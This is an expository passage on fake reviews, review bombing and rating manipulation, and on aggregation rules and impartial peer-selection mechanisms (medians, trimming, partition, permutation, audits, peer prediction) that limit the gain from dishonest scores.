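Requiring proof of purchase protects against sabotage better than against self-promotion. A hotelier who books a room at a rival's hotel has to pay the rival, but one who books a room in their own hotel loses only the booking site's commission. Sellers on Amazon exploit the same weakness by refunding customers who leave five-star reviews. Because these customers bought the product, Amazon marks their reviews as verified purchases.

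The trade in paid reviews is well organised. *Understanding Underground Incentivized Review Services* (2021) found more than 100 Facebook groups where sellers' agents and reviewers met, and three quarters of the paid reviewers in the study said they had found the business through targeted Facebook ads. In *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio sent research assistants into such groups, identified about 1,500 products whose sellers were buying reviews, and tracked those products on Amazon. After the sellers began recruiting reviewers, the average weekly rating rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5, the number of reviews nearly doubled, and sales rose from about 16 units a week to about 20.

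Some sellers had cut prices and bought advertising at the same time, so the reviews may not account for all of the improvement in sales. Amazon's sudden, large-scale deletion of reviews in March 2020 helped to separate the causes. Some sellers had bought reviews just before or during the purge. They had done everything the other sellers did but kept few of the reviews. Compared with their products, the other sellers' products improved in sales rank by about 16%. This comparison assumes that Amazon did not single out particular kinds of product, and He and colleagues checked that the two groups looked alike.

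After sellers stopped buying reviews, their products' average ratings fell from 4.4 stars to 4.1 within eight weeks, and the share of one-star reviews rose sharply, especially for new products. This is evidence against the defence that bought reviews just give good new products the ratings they need before anybody will try them, because real customers should then have gone on praising the products. Some of the one-star reviews may have been compensatory, but even those customers had expected something better.

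Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews posted for these products, compared with 23% for similar products. But half of the deleted reviews had stayed up for more than 53 days, and most of the review-buying campaigns lasted less than a month, so the seller had already made the sales by then. A quicker penalty, such as a lower place in search results, would take away more of the profit.

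In the Facebook groups studied in *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (2024), sellers bought only positive reviews. As in the T-shirt contests, a seller with many rivals gains more by promoting itself than by sabotaging others. A hotel with only one close neighbour has a stronger reason to sabotage that neighbour. Sellers may also plant negative reviews more privately.

### The American rule on fake reviews

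The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has had a specific rule against these practices since October 2024. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*, the rule prohibits fake reviews and reviews that misrepresent the writer's experience. *FTC Warns Companies of Potential Violations of the Consumer Review Rule* (2025) adds that companies may not offer rewards that depend on the opinion expressed, suppress negative reviews, or use insiders' reviews without disclosing the connection. The restriction on rewards would allow Airbnb's coupon, because guests received it for critical reviews too, but would prohibit an Amazon seller's refund for a five-star review.

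The FTC can take violators straight to federal court and seek up to $53,088 for each violation. A seller who makes $50 from a fake review would lose money on average if the chance of paying the full penalty were above about one in a thousand. For an anonymous seller abroad, the chance may well be lower than that.

Enforcement of the rule has only begun. On 22 December 2025, the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies, without naming them or finding that they had broken the rule. KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026) lists some of the conduct described in the letters, including paying employees to collect five-star reviews from friends and family. Inside Privacy's *Consumer Reviews Rule* reports that on 11 May 2026, the Justice Department and Illinois sued Premium Home Service and its owner, alleging violations of this rule and other laws.

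### Reviews written by AI

Generative AI removes the labour of writing a fake review, but a verified purchase still costs money. DLA Piper (2025) reports that on the day of the warning letters, the FTC also cleared an AI company of responsibility for fake reviews, despite an earlier settlement. The businesses that post or buy such reviews remain the obvious targets for enforcement.

AI also weakens detection methods that rely on a review's wording. Mayzlin and colleagues describe an earlier study in which researchers hired people to invent hotel reviews. The invented reviews were vaguer than real ones about the hotel's layout, but Mayzlin and colleagues objected that a hotel's own employee would know the layout. A language model that has the hotel's floor plan and photographs can describe it as well as an employee can.

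Estimates of how many reviews AI writes need care for the same reason. Suppose AI wrote 5% of a site's reviews, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the human ones. It will flag 9.25% of all reviews, nearly twice the true share, and people will have written more than half of the flagged ones. An AI-written review isn't necessarily fake, either, since a guest who stayed at the hotel may have asked a chatbot to tidy up their complaint. A site that wants to remove dishonest reviews does better to check whether the reviewer stayed at the hotel than whether AI wrote the text.

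### Campaigns to sink a score, and to save it

Some of the largest waves of bad ratings come from real customers. In May 2024 Sony announced that PC players of *Helldivers 2* would have to link their game to a PlayStation account, which was unavailable in many countries. Within days, players left more than 200,000 negative reviews on Steam, the store where they had bought the game. Many changed their reviews back to positive after Sony dropped the plan. Only people who have a game can review it on Steam, so requiring proof of purchase could not have stopped the campaign.

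Supporters trying to restore a high average need more votes than the attackers used to lower it. Suppose a product has 1,000 ratings that average 4.2 stars, and 500 people give it one star in protest. The average drops to 3.13. Supporters need 2,000 five-star ratings to bring it back to 4.2, because each protest vote is 3.2 stars below the old average and each supporting vote is only 0.8 above it. If they succeed, the average shows no sign of the dispute, but 71% of the ratings come from it. In the experiment with planted votes on news comments, readers also offset false down-votes, but each comment had only one planted vote.

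Sites can reduce the damage by giving some votes less weight. If the 500 protest votes each counted for a tenth of an ordinary vote, the average would fall only to 4.05. Choosing whose votes to discount is hard. Sites can easily single out new accounts, but discounting their votes would also discount real complaints from first-time customers.

Since 2019, Steam has instead looked for unusual bursts of reviews and had staff investigate them. If the staff decide that a burst is off-topic, Steam leaves the reviews up, marks the period, and excludes it from the score unless a reader chooses otherwise. This is gentler than deletion, but somebody still has to decide what counts as off-topic. Valve, which runs Steam, decided to count complaints about copy protection as off-topic, while acknowledging that some players care about it. A player whose game stops working because of copy protection could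 reasonably disagree. Valve also earns money from the sales that a bad score would discourage.

The objection is strongest when the product has changed. If an update breaks a program on Monday, a thousand one-star reviews on Tuesday are what a good rating system should produce. A filter based only on timing would remove them. A site could instead show the score for the disputed period beside the older score, with a sentence about what happened, and let readers judge whether it matters to them.

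### What to look for in the records

A fight between attackers and supporters leaves many ratings at one star, many at five, and few in between. But honest ratings can also have two peaks, because people with very good or very bad experiences are more likely to write reviews. Plotting verified and unverified ratings separately helps distinguish the two cases. If only the unverified ratings have a large peak at one star, those one-star ratings probably came from outsiders. If both groups have one, the site should check for a faulty batch or a protest by owners before suspecting fraud.

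A burst of reviews is easy to see on a daily chart, though a sale or a television appearance can also cause one. Groups can easily avoid a burst by spreading out their reviews. Amazon India limits how many unverified reviews a product can receive in a day, and *Detecting and Characterizing Extremist Reviewer Groups in Online Product Reviews* (2020) argues that some groups respond by posting extreme reviews across many products of the same brand. Others buy the product in return for unofficial cash back, which makes their reviews verified and exempt from the limit. A chart for the whole brand may show a campaign that isn't visible in the charts for individual products.

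Shared reviewers can also reveal bought reviews. One of the researchers explains in Nautilus' *How Can We Spot Fake Product Reviews* that sellers have to recruit from a relatively small group, so their products share reviewers. Suppose two unrelated products each have 100 reviewers, drawn at random from a million customers. On average, they would share 0.01 reviewers. If each seller bought 50 of those reviews from the same pool of 5,000 people, the expected overlap would be 0.5, or fifty times as much. One shared reviewer doesn't prove that reviews were bought, but a product that shares reviewers with dozens of unrelated products is worth investigating. This method works even when the reviews are well written, including by AI.

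The order of the ratings matters most for detecting retaliation. On eBay, the correlation between the buyer's and seller's ratings was 0.88 when the seller rated second, but 0.35 when the buyer did. A bad sale that annoyed both people could make their ratings similar, but it would not make the order matter so much. A site that stores the ratings without their times would lose this evidence. How often both people rated is weaker evidence. About 70% of buyers and 70% of sellers left a rating, so both would have rated in 49% of sales if they had decided independently. Both rated in 64%, but courtesy alone could explain the difference.

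## Choosing how to combine the scores

An organiser who can't tell which scores are dishonest can still combine them in a way that limits the damage. The usual choices are the mean, the median (the middle score) and the trimmed mean (the average after removing the highest and lowest scores).

### Three rules on one panel

Suppose five raters think an entry deserves 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8, but one of the two who think it deserves a 7 writes 0 instead.

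| | Honest scores | One 7 becomes 0 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.8 | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 6.67 | 6.33 | 0.33 |
| Median | 7 | 6 | 1 |

The trimmed mean and the median both limit the damage, but the median falls three times as far as the trimmed mean. The median moves from one rater's score to the next, and on a small panel the gap between them can be large. If the other four scores, in order, are a, b, c and d, the fifth rater can move the median anywhere from b to c and can move the trimmed mean by up to (d − a)/3. With the other scores at 2, 6, 6 and 10, the fifth rater can move the trimmed mean by up to 2.67 points but can't move the median. The median is therefore safest when the middle scores agree and least safe when the panel splits into two camps.

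The median of a large group is very hard to shift. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, describe an experiment that the statistician Francis Galton reported in 1907. About 800 visitors to a country fair guessed the weight of an ox. Their median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. A few guesses of zero or a million pounds would not have changed the median.

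### Why the median does not reward exaggeration

Suppose Ana wants an entry to finish with a 6, and the median is 7 with her honest 6 included. Her score is below the median, so lowering it to 0 changes nothing, and raising it above 7 could only push the result further from what she wants. If her score is the median, she already has the result she wants. An honest score is therefore always at least as good for her as any other, which makes the median strategyproof. This assumes her preferences are "single-peaked", meaning that she has one ideal result and likes results less the further they are from it in either direction.

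The economist Hervé Moulin found in 1980 which other rules have this property. His theorem, which the survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) sets out, covers rules that treat all raters alike and never pick a result when everyone would prefer some other one. If preferences are single-peaked, every strategyproof rule of this kind has the form

result = median(x₁, …, xₙ, f₁, …, fₙ₋₁)

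where x₁ to xₙ are the raters' scores and f₁ to fₙ₋₁ are fixed scores that the organiser chooses in advance. With five raters, two fixed scores at the bottom of the scale and two at the top cancel out and leave the ordinary median. Three at the bottom and one at the top make the result the second-lowest score. Four friends would then have to act together to lift a poor entry, but two enemies could sink a good one. A funder that worries more about favouritism than sabotage might accept that.

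On a scale from 0 to 10, the organiser could also space the fixed scores evenly, at 2, 4, 6 and 8. The panel above then gives a 6, and still does after one rater changes a 7 to a 0. Compensating raters would reach the same result under the mean if they kept revising their votes. LeGrand and Cytron looked for the fixed scores that would bring the result closest to the mean of critics' ratings for 4,581 films. With the best set they found, the result typically differed from the mean by about three points out of 100, so a strategyproof rule need not give very different results from the mean. Other kinds of ratings might need different fixed scores.

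With an even number of raters there are two middle scores, and averaging them gives raters a reason to exaggerate again. If the scores are 5, 6, 8 and 9, the rater who gave the 6 can lower the result from 7 to 6.5 by writing 5. Always using the lower of the two middle scores removes that reason.

### Contestants and coalitions

A contestant wants a rival to get the lowest possible result, 0. Moulin's theorem still applies, but it guarantees only that 0 is the contestant's best vote. In the theorem, an honest rater reports the result they want, which matches their judgement of the work only if they want the result to be accurate. The median therefore limits the effect of a contestant's vote but does not make the vote sincere.

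The cap also depends on the saboteur's honest score. *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking* (Balinski and Laraki, 2007) defines strategyproof grading without assuming anything about judges' motives. Under this definition, a judge who scored above the final grade can't raise it by changing the score, and a judge who scored below it can't lower it. In the panel of 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8, only the three raters who gave a 7 or an 8 could reduce the median, while all five could reduce the mean.

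Moulin's result also extends to groups, but only to those whose members all prefer the changed result for this entry. Collusion rings can therefore still move a median, because a member may have nothing against the entry and vote 0 in return for a partner's favour elsewhere.

If both raters who gave a 7 vote 0 instead, the mean and the trimmed mean both fall to 4, because trimming removes only one of the zeros. The median falls only to 6. If the rater who gave the 8 also votes 0, the mean falls to 2.4, the trimmed mean to 2 and the median to 0. The trimmed mean therefore changes least with one saboteur, the median with two, and the plain mean with three. An organiser worried about two saboteurs could use nine raters and drop the two highest and two lowest scores, which would remove both zeros.

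Some raters don't have a single ideal result. A friend of an author might want a paper to get a 9 and win a prize, or a 3 and go quickly to another journal, but dread a 6 and a year of revisions. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2026) allows for such preferences. It calls a manipulation obvious if a group can recognise it from the range of results its votes leave possible, without knowing how anyone else will vote. Under rules where a majority's first choice always wins, which include the median for an odd number of raters, groups smaller than half never have an obvious manipulation, but some bare majorities do. On a panel of five, two colluders would need some idea of how the others were voting, while three might not.

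### What trimming did to ski judges

Trimming might also make raters more honest, by making extreme scores less useful or more embarrassing. Krumer and colleagues tested this in freeski halfpipe, an Olympic event in which skiers perform tricks in a large channel of snow. Each judge gives a run a single score from 0 to 100. Before the 2018/19 season, five judges scored each run and all their scores counted. From that season on, six or occasionally seven judges scored each run, and the highest and lowest scores did not count.

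Krumer and colleagues collected 29,383 scores for 5,305 runs at World Cups, World Championships and Olympic Games from 2012/13 to 2023/24. They compared scores from judges of the skier's own nationality with the other judges' scores for the same runs.

| | Before trimming | After trimming |
|---|---|---|
| Compatriot's extra points, men | 0.43 | −0.10 |
| Compatriot's extra points, women | 0.58 | 0.21 |
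| Compatriot gave the highest score, men | 28.1% (20% by chance) | 19.4% (16.7% by chance) |
| Compatriot gave the highest score, women | 27.9% (20% by chance) | 21.2% (16.7% by chance) |

After allowing for some judges being more generous than others, Krumer and colleagues put the bias for men and women together at 0.365 points before the change and 0.125 after it. The first figure is clearly above zero and the second could be chance, and they conclude that trimming improved the judges' behaviour. But the fall of 0.24 points has a standard error of 0.168, so the data are consistent with anything from a fall of 0.57 to a rise of 0.09. The bias fell most clearly in men's finals, from 0.635 to 0.105, and hardly changed in women's finals, from 0.477 to 0.468.

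The larger panel probably doesn't explain the 66% fall in the measured gap. Krumer and colleagues calculate that, if the other judges scored as before, a sixth judge could shrink the gap by at most 20%, and by that much only if the new judge always agreed with the compatriot.

A scoring alert is harder to dismiss. From the 2019/20 season, a computer warned the head judge when a score was far from the others, which the head judge had previously checked by hand. Krumer and colleagues point out that judges' scores for the same run did not become more alike afterwards. However, an alert that prevented only a few extreme cases of favouritism might reduce national bias without noticeably changing the overall spread of scores. The 2018/19 season had trimming without the alert, but one season provides too little data to separate the two effects with much confidence.

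Public embarrassment may also have mattered. The official results cross out the highest and lowest scores, so anyone can see when a judge's score for a compatriot didn't count. Trimming alone still leaves a reason to cheat. Suppose five judges give 90, 90, 92, 93 and 93, and the sixth, who is from the athlete's country, thinks the run deserves a 91. Writing 99 instead raises the trimmed mean from 91.5 to 92, because the 99 is dropped in place of a 93. Without trimming, the same lie would raise the mean by 1.33 points. Trimming therefore removes more than half of the gain, and the embarrassment of a crossed-out score may deter judges from seeking the rest.

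The people on the panels changed too. Of the 55 judges in the data, 29 judged before the change and 38 after it, so only 12 judged in both periods. The new judges may have been less nationalistic. Snowboard halfpipe, which had always trimmed its scores, could have shown whether bias was falling anyway, but Krumer and colleagues did not use it as a comparison. Their study makes it plausible that trimming encourages honesty, but the main reason to adopt it is that it limits the damage from a single bad score.

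### What happened in the laboratory

Trimming had little effect on honesty in an experiment reported in *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* (Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris, 2023). The details here come from an earlier version, *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation* (Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2019). The researchers put 135 students into groups of five, and each group chose a number from 1 to 100. Each student had a target and earned more the closer the group's number came to it. The students knew everyone's targets, and they could see each other's votes and change their own until time ran out.

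On average, students voted 20.3 points away from their targets under the mean, 19.5 under the trimmed mean and 12.5 under the median. The difference between the mean and the trimmed mean could easily be due to chance. An example from the 2019 paper, converted to a scale from 0 to 100, shows why people still exaggerate under the trimmed mean. Five people have targets of 5, 15, 25, 65 and 85. If the first three vote 0 and the other two vote 100, the trimmed mean is 33. If the person with a target of 25 votes 25 instead, the trimmed mean rises to 42, which is further from that person's target.

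Even the median did not make most people honest. In *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021), 120 subjects divided a budget among three projects, again in groups of five with different targets. Some groups used the mean, and others used the median for each project, scaled so that the total matched the budget. About 19% of votes were sincere under this median rule and 6% under the mean. The scaling occasionally made it profitable to lie, but none of the subjects found the lie that would have helped them.

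Most of the insincere votes under the median rule came from people whose votes made no difference. When subjects knew everyone's targets, those in the deciding position voted sincerely 42% of the time and the rest 19%. Some subjects later wrote that they had "tried to irritate the others". Average payoffs were still about 18% higher under the median rule. But a strategyproof rule doesn't make every score informative, which matters if an organiser passes individual scores on to contestants as feedback.

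The students and the ski judges wanted different results. The students were also anonymous, while the judges had their names on their scores. Anonymity may explain why trimming seems to have worked better on the judges. If so, trimming anonymous scores will limit the damage from dishonest votes but do little to discourage them.

### The cost to an honest panel

Trimmed means and medians discard some information, which is a waste if every rater is honest. Suppose raters' errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The mean of five scores will typically be off by 0.45 points, the trimmed mean by 0.48 and the median by 0.54. The median would need about seven raters to be as precise as the mean of five. Medians of whole-number scores also produce many ties, so a contest with 100 entries would need a second rule to break them.

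The median can also ignore a large minority. In LeGrand and Cytron's example, votes of 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1 have a median of 0 and a mean of 0.4. Under the median, a design that two in five raters score 1 would get the same result as a design that every rater scores 0.

Dietrich and List describe another problem that arises when a panel judges several related quantities. Suppose three raters score a paper for originality and clarity, and the total is the sum of the two. They give 9 and 1, 1 and 9, and 8 and 8. The median for each criterion is 8, and these add up to 16, but the median of the three totals is 10. The means are consistent here, since 6 for each criterion adds up to the mean total of 12, but means can also conflict if the total is a product. The organiser should announce in advance which calculation decides the result.

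### Correcting for harsh and generous raters

At a conference each reviewer sees only a few papers, so a good paper may lose because it went to two harsh reviewers. A common remedy is to rescale each reviewer's scores:

adjusted score = (score − reviewer's average) / reviewer's standard deviation

One reviewer's scores of 2, 4 and 6 then count the same as another's 6, 7 and 8. This is fair if both reviewed equally good papers, but with only three papers each, one of them may have been given weaker papers.

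Dividing by the standard deviation can also turn a mild criticism into a severe one. The last paper gets an adjusted score of −1.73 whether a reviewer gives 7, 7, 7 and 6 or 7, 7, 7 and 0. Subtracting the average without dividing avoids this, but it still lets a reviewer help a friend by marking everyone else down. If the reviewer thinks all four papers deserve a 7 and scores them honestly, each gets an adjusted score of 0. If the reviewer gives the friend's paper 7 and the others 3, the friend's paper gets +3 and the others −1. Taking the median of the adjusted scores would not remove this temptation, because a reviewer's score for one paper now affects that reviewer's adjusted scores for the others.

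It is safer to estimate a reviewer's harshness from earlier rounds in which the reviewer had no stake, since current scores can't change that estimate. *Grading and ranking a large number of candidates* (Laraki and Varloot, 2023) describes strategyproof rules for raters who each see only some of the entries, again assuming single-peaked preferences. It reports that adding artificial votes can reduce the unfairness when an entry's raters are too generous or too harsh.

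### Weighting raters by past agreement

An organiser can also give more weight to raters who have usually agreed with the panel. Suppose that, of five raters, one has typically scored entries two points from the panel's result and the other four have typically been one point away. If weights are inversely proportional to the square of that distance, the first rater gets a quarter of the weight each of the others gets. If that rater gives an entry 2 and the other four give it 7, the weighted mean is 6.71, compared with 6 with equal weights.

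Like compensation, weighting raters by their agreement with the panel weakens a lone honest critic as much as a saboteur. A saboteur can build up weight by agreeing with the panel when nothing is at stake, then use it against one rival. Colluders who always agree with each other may gain weight too. Raters who know about the weighting have a reason to guess the majority's opinion instead of giving their own. It would be better to weight raters by how well their scores predicted something the panel doesn't control, such as whether a study's findings held up, but that information may take years to arrive.

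Rescaling and weighting can both penalise honest dissent. Rescaling discards a reviewer's sincere judgement that every paper in the batch is poor, and weighting gradually reduces the influence of one who often disagrees. Trimming can also discard a justified objection, but it doesn't reduce the reviewer's influence on later entries. Under any of these rules, an organiser can protect dissenters by having somebody read the written reasons whenever an entry's scores differ by, say, five or more points.

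The table below starts from the honest panel's scores of 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8. The first saboteur changes one 7, the second changes the other 7, and the third changes the 8, each to a 0.

| Rule | What one rater can do | What a coalition can do | What is lost when everyone is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Lower 6.8 to 5.4 | Two lower it to 4, three to 2.4 | Nothing, though an honest blunder counts in full |
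| Trimmed mean | Lower 6.67 to 6.33 | Two lower it to 4, three to 2 | A little precision, and a lone justified objection |
| Median | Lower 7 to 6 | Two lower it to 6, three to 0 | More precision, many ties, and the views of a large minority |
| Median with fixed scores at 2, 4, 6 and 8 | Nothing here: it stays at 6 | Two leave it at 6, three lower it to 4 | Many differences in quality: 6, 6, 10, 10 and 10 would also get a 6 |
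| Mean of rescaled scores | Lower a rival and raise the other entries they rated | Do the same for several friends at once | Real differences between one reviewer's batch and another's |
| Mean weighted by past agreement | More than under the plain mean, after building up a good record | Gain weight by agreeing with each other | The opinions of people who often disagree with the panel |

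## Removing the gain from a dishonest vote

Trimmed means and medians limit the effect of a dishonest score, but a contestant who marks down a rival may still gain from it. Olckers and Walsh sort the ways of removing that gain into three groups, which an organiser can combine. Impartial mechanisms stop contestants' reports from affecting their own chances, audits check some reports and punish false ones, and rewards pay people for reports that appear truthful.

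### Letting each group judge the other

The simplest impartial mechanism, called a partition, splits the contestants into groups and has each contestant judge only people in other groups. Suppose six designers compete for two prizes. The organiser draws lots and puts Ana, Ben and Carla in one group and Dev, Eva and Finn in the other. Each designer scores the three designs in the other group from 0 to 10, and the highest-scoring design in each group wins a prize.

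| First group | Average score | Second group | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | Dev | 6 |
| Ben | 8 | Eva | 5 |
| Carla | 4 | Finn | 3 |

Ana and Dev win. Ben could have given Dev a 0, but then Eva would have won the prize instead of Dev. Ben would still have finished behind Ana, because only Dev, Eva and Finn decide the order of Ben's group.

Without this protection, Ben would have won a prize, since his design scored two points more than Dev's. With six contestants, the draw puts the two best in the same group 40% of the time, and in a large contest nearly half the time. Each design also gets three reviews instead of a possible five.

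### A guarantee for choosing one winner

If there is only one prize, one group can judge while the other competes. In a version by Noga Alon and colleagues, a coin toss makes each person a judge or a candidate. People nominate as many others as they like, and the candidate with the most nominations from judges wins. *Optimal Impartial Selection* (Fischer and Klimm, 2013) explains why the winner has, on average, at least a quarter as many nominations as the person with the most nominations overall. That person is a candidate half the time, and on average half of the people who nominated them are judges.

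The result is as bad as a quarter only in a large group where one person makes the only nomination. If Ben nominates Ana and everybody else abstains, Ana wins on merit only when she is a candidate and Ben is a judge. The guarantee improves with more nominations. If the most popular person has Δ of them, and Δ is even, the guaranteed fraction is

½ − C(Δ, Δ/2) / 2^(Δ+2)

where C(Δ, Δ/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the Δ nominators. This gives 37.5% for two nominations and 44% for ten. It never reaches one half, because the most popular person is a judge half the time.

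Fischer and Klimm's permutation mechanism wastes fewer nominations by letting people compete first and judge afterwards. The organiser puts everyone in a random order and makes the first person the provisional winner. For each later person in turn, the organiser counts the nominations they received from people earlier in the order, leaving out any from the provisional winner. If that count is at least as high as the provisional winner's, the later person becomes the new provisional winner, and the previous one's nominations now count too. The mechanism is impartial because it uses a person's nominations only after that person can no longer win.

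Suppose Ana, Ben and Dev each nominate Carla, and Carla nominates Ana. If the order is Ana, Ben, Carla, Dev, then Ben replaces Ana when neither has any nominations. Carla replaces Ben because she has Ana's nomination, and then gets Ben's as well. Dev has none, so Carla wins. If Carla comes first, nobody ahead of her can nominate her, and Ana wins with Carla's single nomination. Carla therefore wins three times in four. Refusing to nominate Ana wouldn't improve her chances, because somebody would still replace her whenever she comes first.

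The permutation mechanism guarantees that the winner has, on average, at least half as many nominations as the most popular person, and no impartial mechanism can guarantee more. To see why, suppose Ana and Ben nominate each other and everybody else abstains. They can't both have more than a 50% chance of winning, so suppose Ana's chance is 50% or less. Now Ana withdraws her nomination of Ben. Her chance can't change, because the mechanism is impartial. But she is now the only person with a nomination, and at least half the time she still loses to somebody who has none.

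Real contests should do better than this, since the argument depends on a group with only one or two nominations. If everyone has to nominate somebody, the permutation mechanism guarantees at least 7/12. *Improved Bounds for Single-Nomination Impartial Selection* (Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm, 2023) proves that if everyone nominates exactly one person, the permutation mechanism guarantees 2/3, and no impartial mechanism can guarantee more than about 72%.

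All these guarantees depend on a lottery, which losing contestants may resent. But an impartial mechanism that always awards one prize without a lottery has a worse defect, because it must sometimes choose a person with no nominations or pass over a person whom everybody else nominated.

### Letting the prizes follow the scores

Ben lost because the organiser had fixed the number of prizes at one per group. Aziz, Lev and colleagues (2019), in *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment*, let that number depend on the scores. In their method, Exact Dollar Partition, the organiser makes several groups, and everyone grades a few people outside their own. The organiser then rescales each person's grades to add up to 1, as if everyone had a dollar to share out. Each group gets a quota,

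quota = number of prizes × (dollars the group received / number of contestants)

and its highest scorers win that many prizes.

In Aziz and colleagues' example, eight people in four pairs compete for five prizes. The pairs receive 1.95, 1.95, 1.63 and 2.47 dollars, so their quotas are 1.22, 1.22, 1.02 and 1.55 prizes. A lottery rounds each quota up or down so that each pair gets exactly its quota on average. The most likely outcome is two prizes for the last pair and one for each of the others. A person can't raise their own group's quota by lying, because their dollar always goes to other groups.

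For the same reason, the method would not have helped Ben. With only two groups, everybody's dollar goes to the other group, so the prizes always split evenly. With three pairs, a pair containing the two best designers could have received at most four of the six dollars. Its quota would have been at most 1.33 prizes, so both designers would have won at most one time in three. The limit is looser in a larger contest. With 100 contestants in ten groups and ten prizes, one group could win up to nine.

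In simulations, Aziz and colleagues found that their method picked the best contestants more often than the other impartial mechanisms did. But dividing a dollar loses some information, because a grader who thinks both designs are excellent gives each 50 cents, and so does one who thinks both are terrible.

### When papers have several authors

Conferences are harder to split, because a reviewer may have written several papers and each paper may have several authors. Suppose Ben wrote one paper with Ana and another with Carla. If the two papers were in different halves, Ben would rank the rivals of one of his own papers. The method in *On Strategyproof Conference Peer Review* keeps all linked authors and papers in the same half. Each half reviews the other's papers, and the organiser ranks the papers within each half and then interleaves the two rankings.

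Long chains of co-authors could make this impossible. At ICLR 2017, which received 489 papers from 1,417 authors, one chain connected 133 papers and 371 authors. The researchers found that if the 50 authors with the most papers had been excused from reviewing, the largest chain would have shrunk to 18 papers. ICLR has since grown to more than 20,000 papers, so its organisers would need to check whether excusing a few people is still enough. Those people may also be some of the most experienced reviewers.

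Splitting the conference also makes it harder to find the right expert for each paper. In data from ICLR 2018, it reduced the average match between papers and reviewers' expertise by 11%. Interleaving adds a smaller loss, because it treats the two halves as equally good. If a conference splits 1,000 papers at random and accepts 125 from each half, one half will typically contain about 132 of the best 250, so about seven good papers will lose their places to weaker ones from the other half.

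The researchers also proved that, under mild assumptions about who wrote what, no strategyproof method can guarantee that one paper ranks above another whenever all the reviewers who read both agree that the first is better.

### Adding or withholding prizes

An organiser who can change the number of prizes may not need groups. Suppose each person nominates one other, and Ana has three nominations, including Ben's, while Ben has two. Ben could have tied with Ana by nominating somebody with no other support. A rule called plurality with runners-up removes this temptation. Everyone who ties for first place wins, and so does a runner-up who nominated the sole leader and is only one nomination behind, so Ben gets a prize whether or not he nominates Ana.

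The drawback is that the organiser may need many prizes. If five people each nominate the next person in a circle, each receives one nomination and all five win.

The organiser can also withhold the prize unless somebody receives more than half of the nominations, a rule that Olckers and Walsh describe. Voters can't change their own total, and a rival's total doesn't affect whether they win. Marking down a rival also gains nothing if a funder promises, before seeing the scores, to support every proposal that averages at least 7 out of 10, provided that the funder has enough money for all that pass.

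Most funders have a fixed budget, so it helps that a mechanism called Credible Subset never exceeds a fixed number of prizes. But it sometimes awards none. By Aziz and colleagues' formula, a contest with ten prizes in which everyone reviews five people can end with no winner up to a third of the time, which few funders could explain to their applicants.

### Checking some of the reports

Impartial mechanisms remove a reason to lie without adding a reason to be careful. As Olckers and Walsh point out, a contestant who cares only about winning has no reason to prefer an honest report to a random one. Audits can supply that reason. They deter cheating if

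chance of getting caught × cost of the punishment > gain from lying

Suppose a contestant has a 20% chance of a $1,000 prize and can raise it to 23% by marking down a rival. This raises the contestant's expected winnings by $30. An expert checks the reviews of one contestant in every 20 and recognises a dishonest review 60% of the time. The chance of getting caught is 3%, so the punishment must cost the contestant more than $1,000 to deter cheating. Disqualification costs only 23% of the prize, or $230, so the expected loss is $6.90 and cheating pays. To deter it by disqualification alone, the organiser would have to check more than one contestant in five.

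A harsher punishment, such as a ban from future contests, would allow fewer checks but would do more harm to an honest person who disagreed with the expert. Audits therefore work much better for questions with checkable answers, such as whether a student solved a mathematics problem, than for research proposals, on which honest experts often disagree.

Auditors can do less work by choosing carefully what to check. If one villager claims to be poor and a neighbour disagrees, an aid agency can investigate only that household. Teachers can instead grade a few assignments themselves and have many students grade the same ones. Suppose a teacher with 300 students grades ten assignments and includes one of them among the five that each student must grade. A student who lies about one of the five then has a 20% chance of choosing the one the teacher has graded. By grading ten assignments, the teacher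 can check 300 of the students' 1,500 grades. Students who compare notes might notice which assignments recur, so the teacher should use different sets for different classes.

### Paying for agreement, and for more than agreement

Peer prediction pays raters according to how their reports relate to other raters' reports, so it can be used when nobody can check the truth. Suppose Ana and Ben each say whether a grant application is good or poor. Half the applications are good, and each rater independently judges correctly 80% of the time. The organiser pays each of them $1 whenever they agree. If Ben is honest, Ana will agree with him 68% of the time if she is honest too (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), but only 32% of the time if she always reports the opposite of what she thinks.

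Honesty is an equilibrium because neither rater can gain by changing their behaviour alone. But it is also an equilibrium for both raters to always say "good". They then agree every time and earn the full dollar, which is more than honesty pays, and the organiser learns nothing from their ratings.

Later mechanisms remove the gain from this by using several applications. They reward Ana and Ben when their answers on the same application agree, and penalize them when Ana's answer on one application agrees with Ben's answer on a different one.

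| What the raters do | Agreement on the same application | Agreement on different applications | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 68% | 50% | 18 cents |
| Both always say "good" | 100% | 100% | nothing |
| Ana reverses her answers and Ben is honest | 32% | 50% | −18 cents |
| Both say "good" if the title is long | 100% | 50% | 50 cents |

The last row assumes that half the titles are long. It pays best because both raters can measure a title's length perfectly but make errors when they judge quality. The payment rewards agreement about anything both raters can see, whether or not it relates to quality. An organiser could guard against this by including a few applications whose quality is already known, which is a form of audit.

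In another form of peer prediction, raters give their own answer and a forecast of what the others will say. In the version that Olckers and Walsh describe, raters expect to earn the most by giving both truthfully, if the others are truthful too.

### Entrepreneurs who ranked each other

In *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022) tested this second form of peer prediction with 1,345 owners of very small businesses near Amravati in India. They put neighbours into groups of five and asked them to rank themselves and one another by how much a $100 grant would raise each person's profits. Then they gave grants to a third of the participants by lottery, which let them compare the predictions with what happened.

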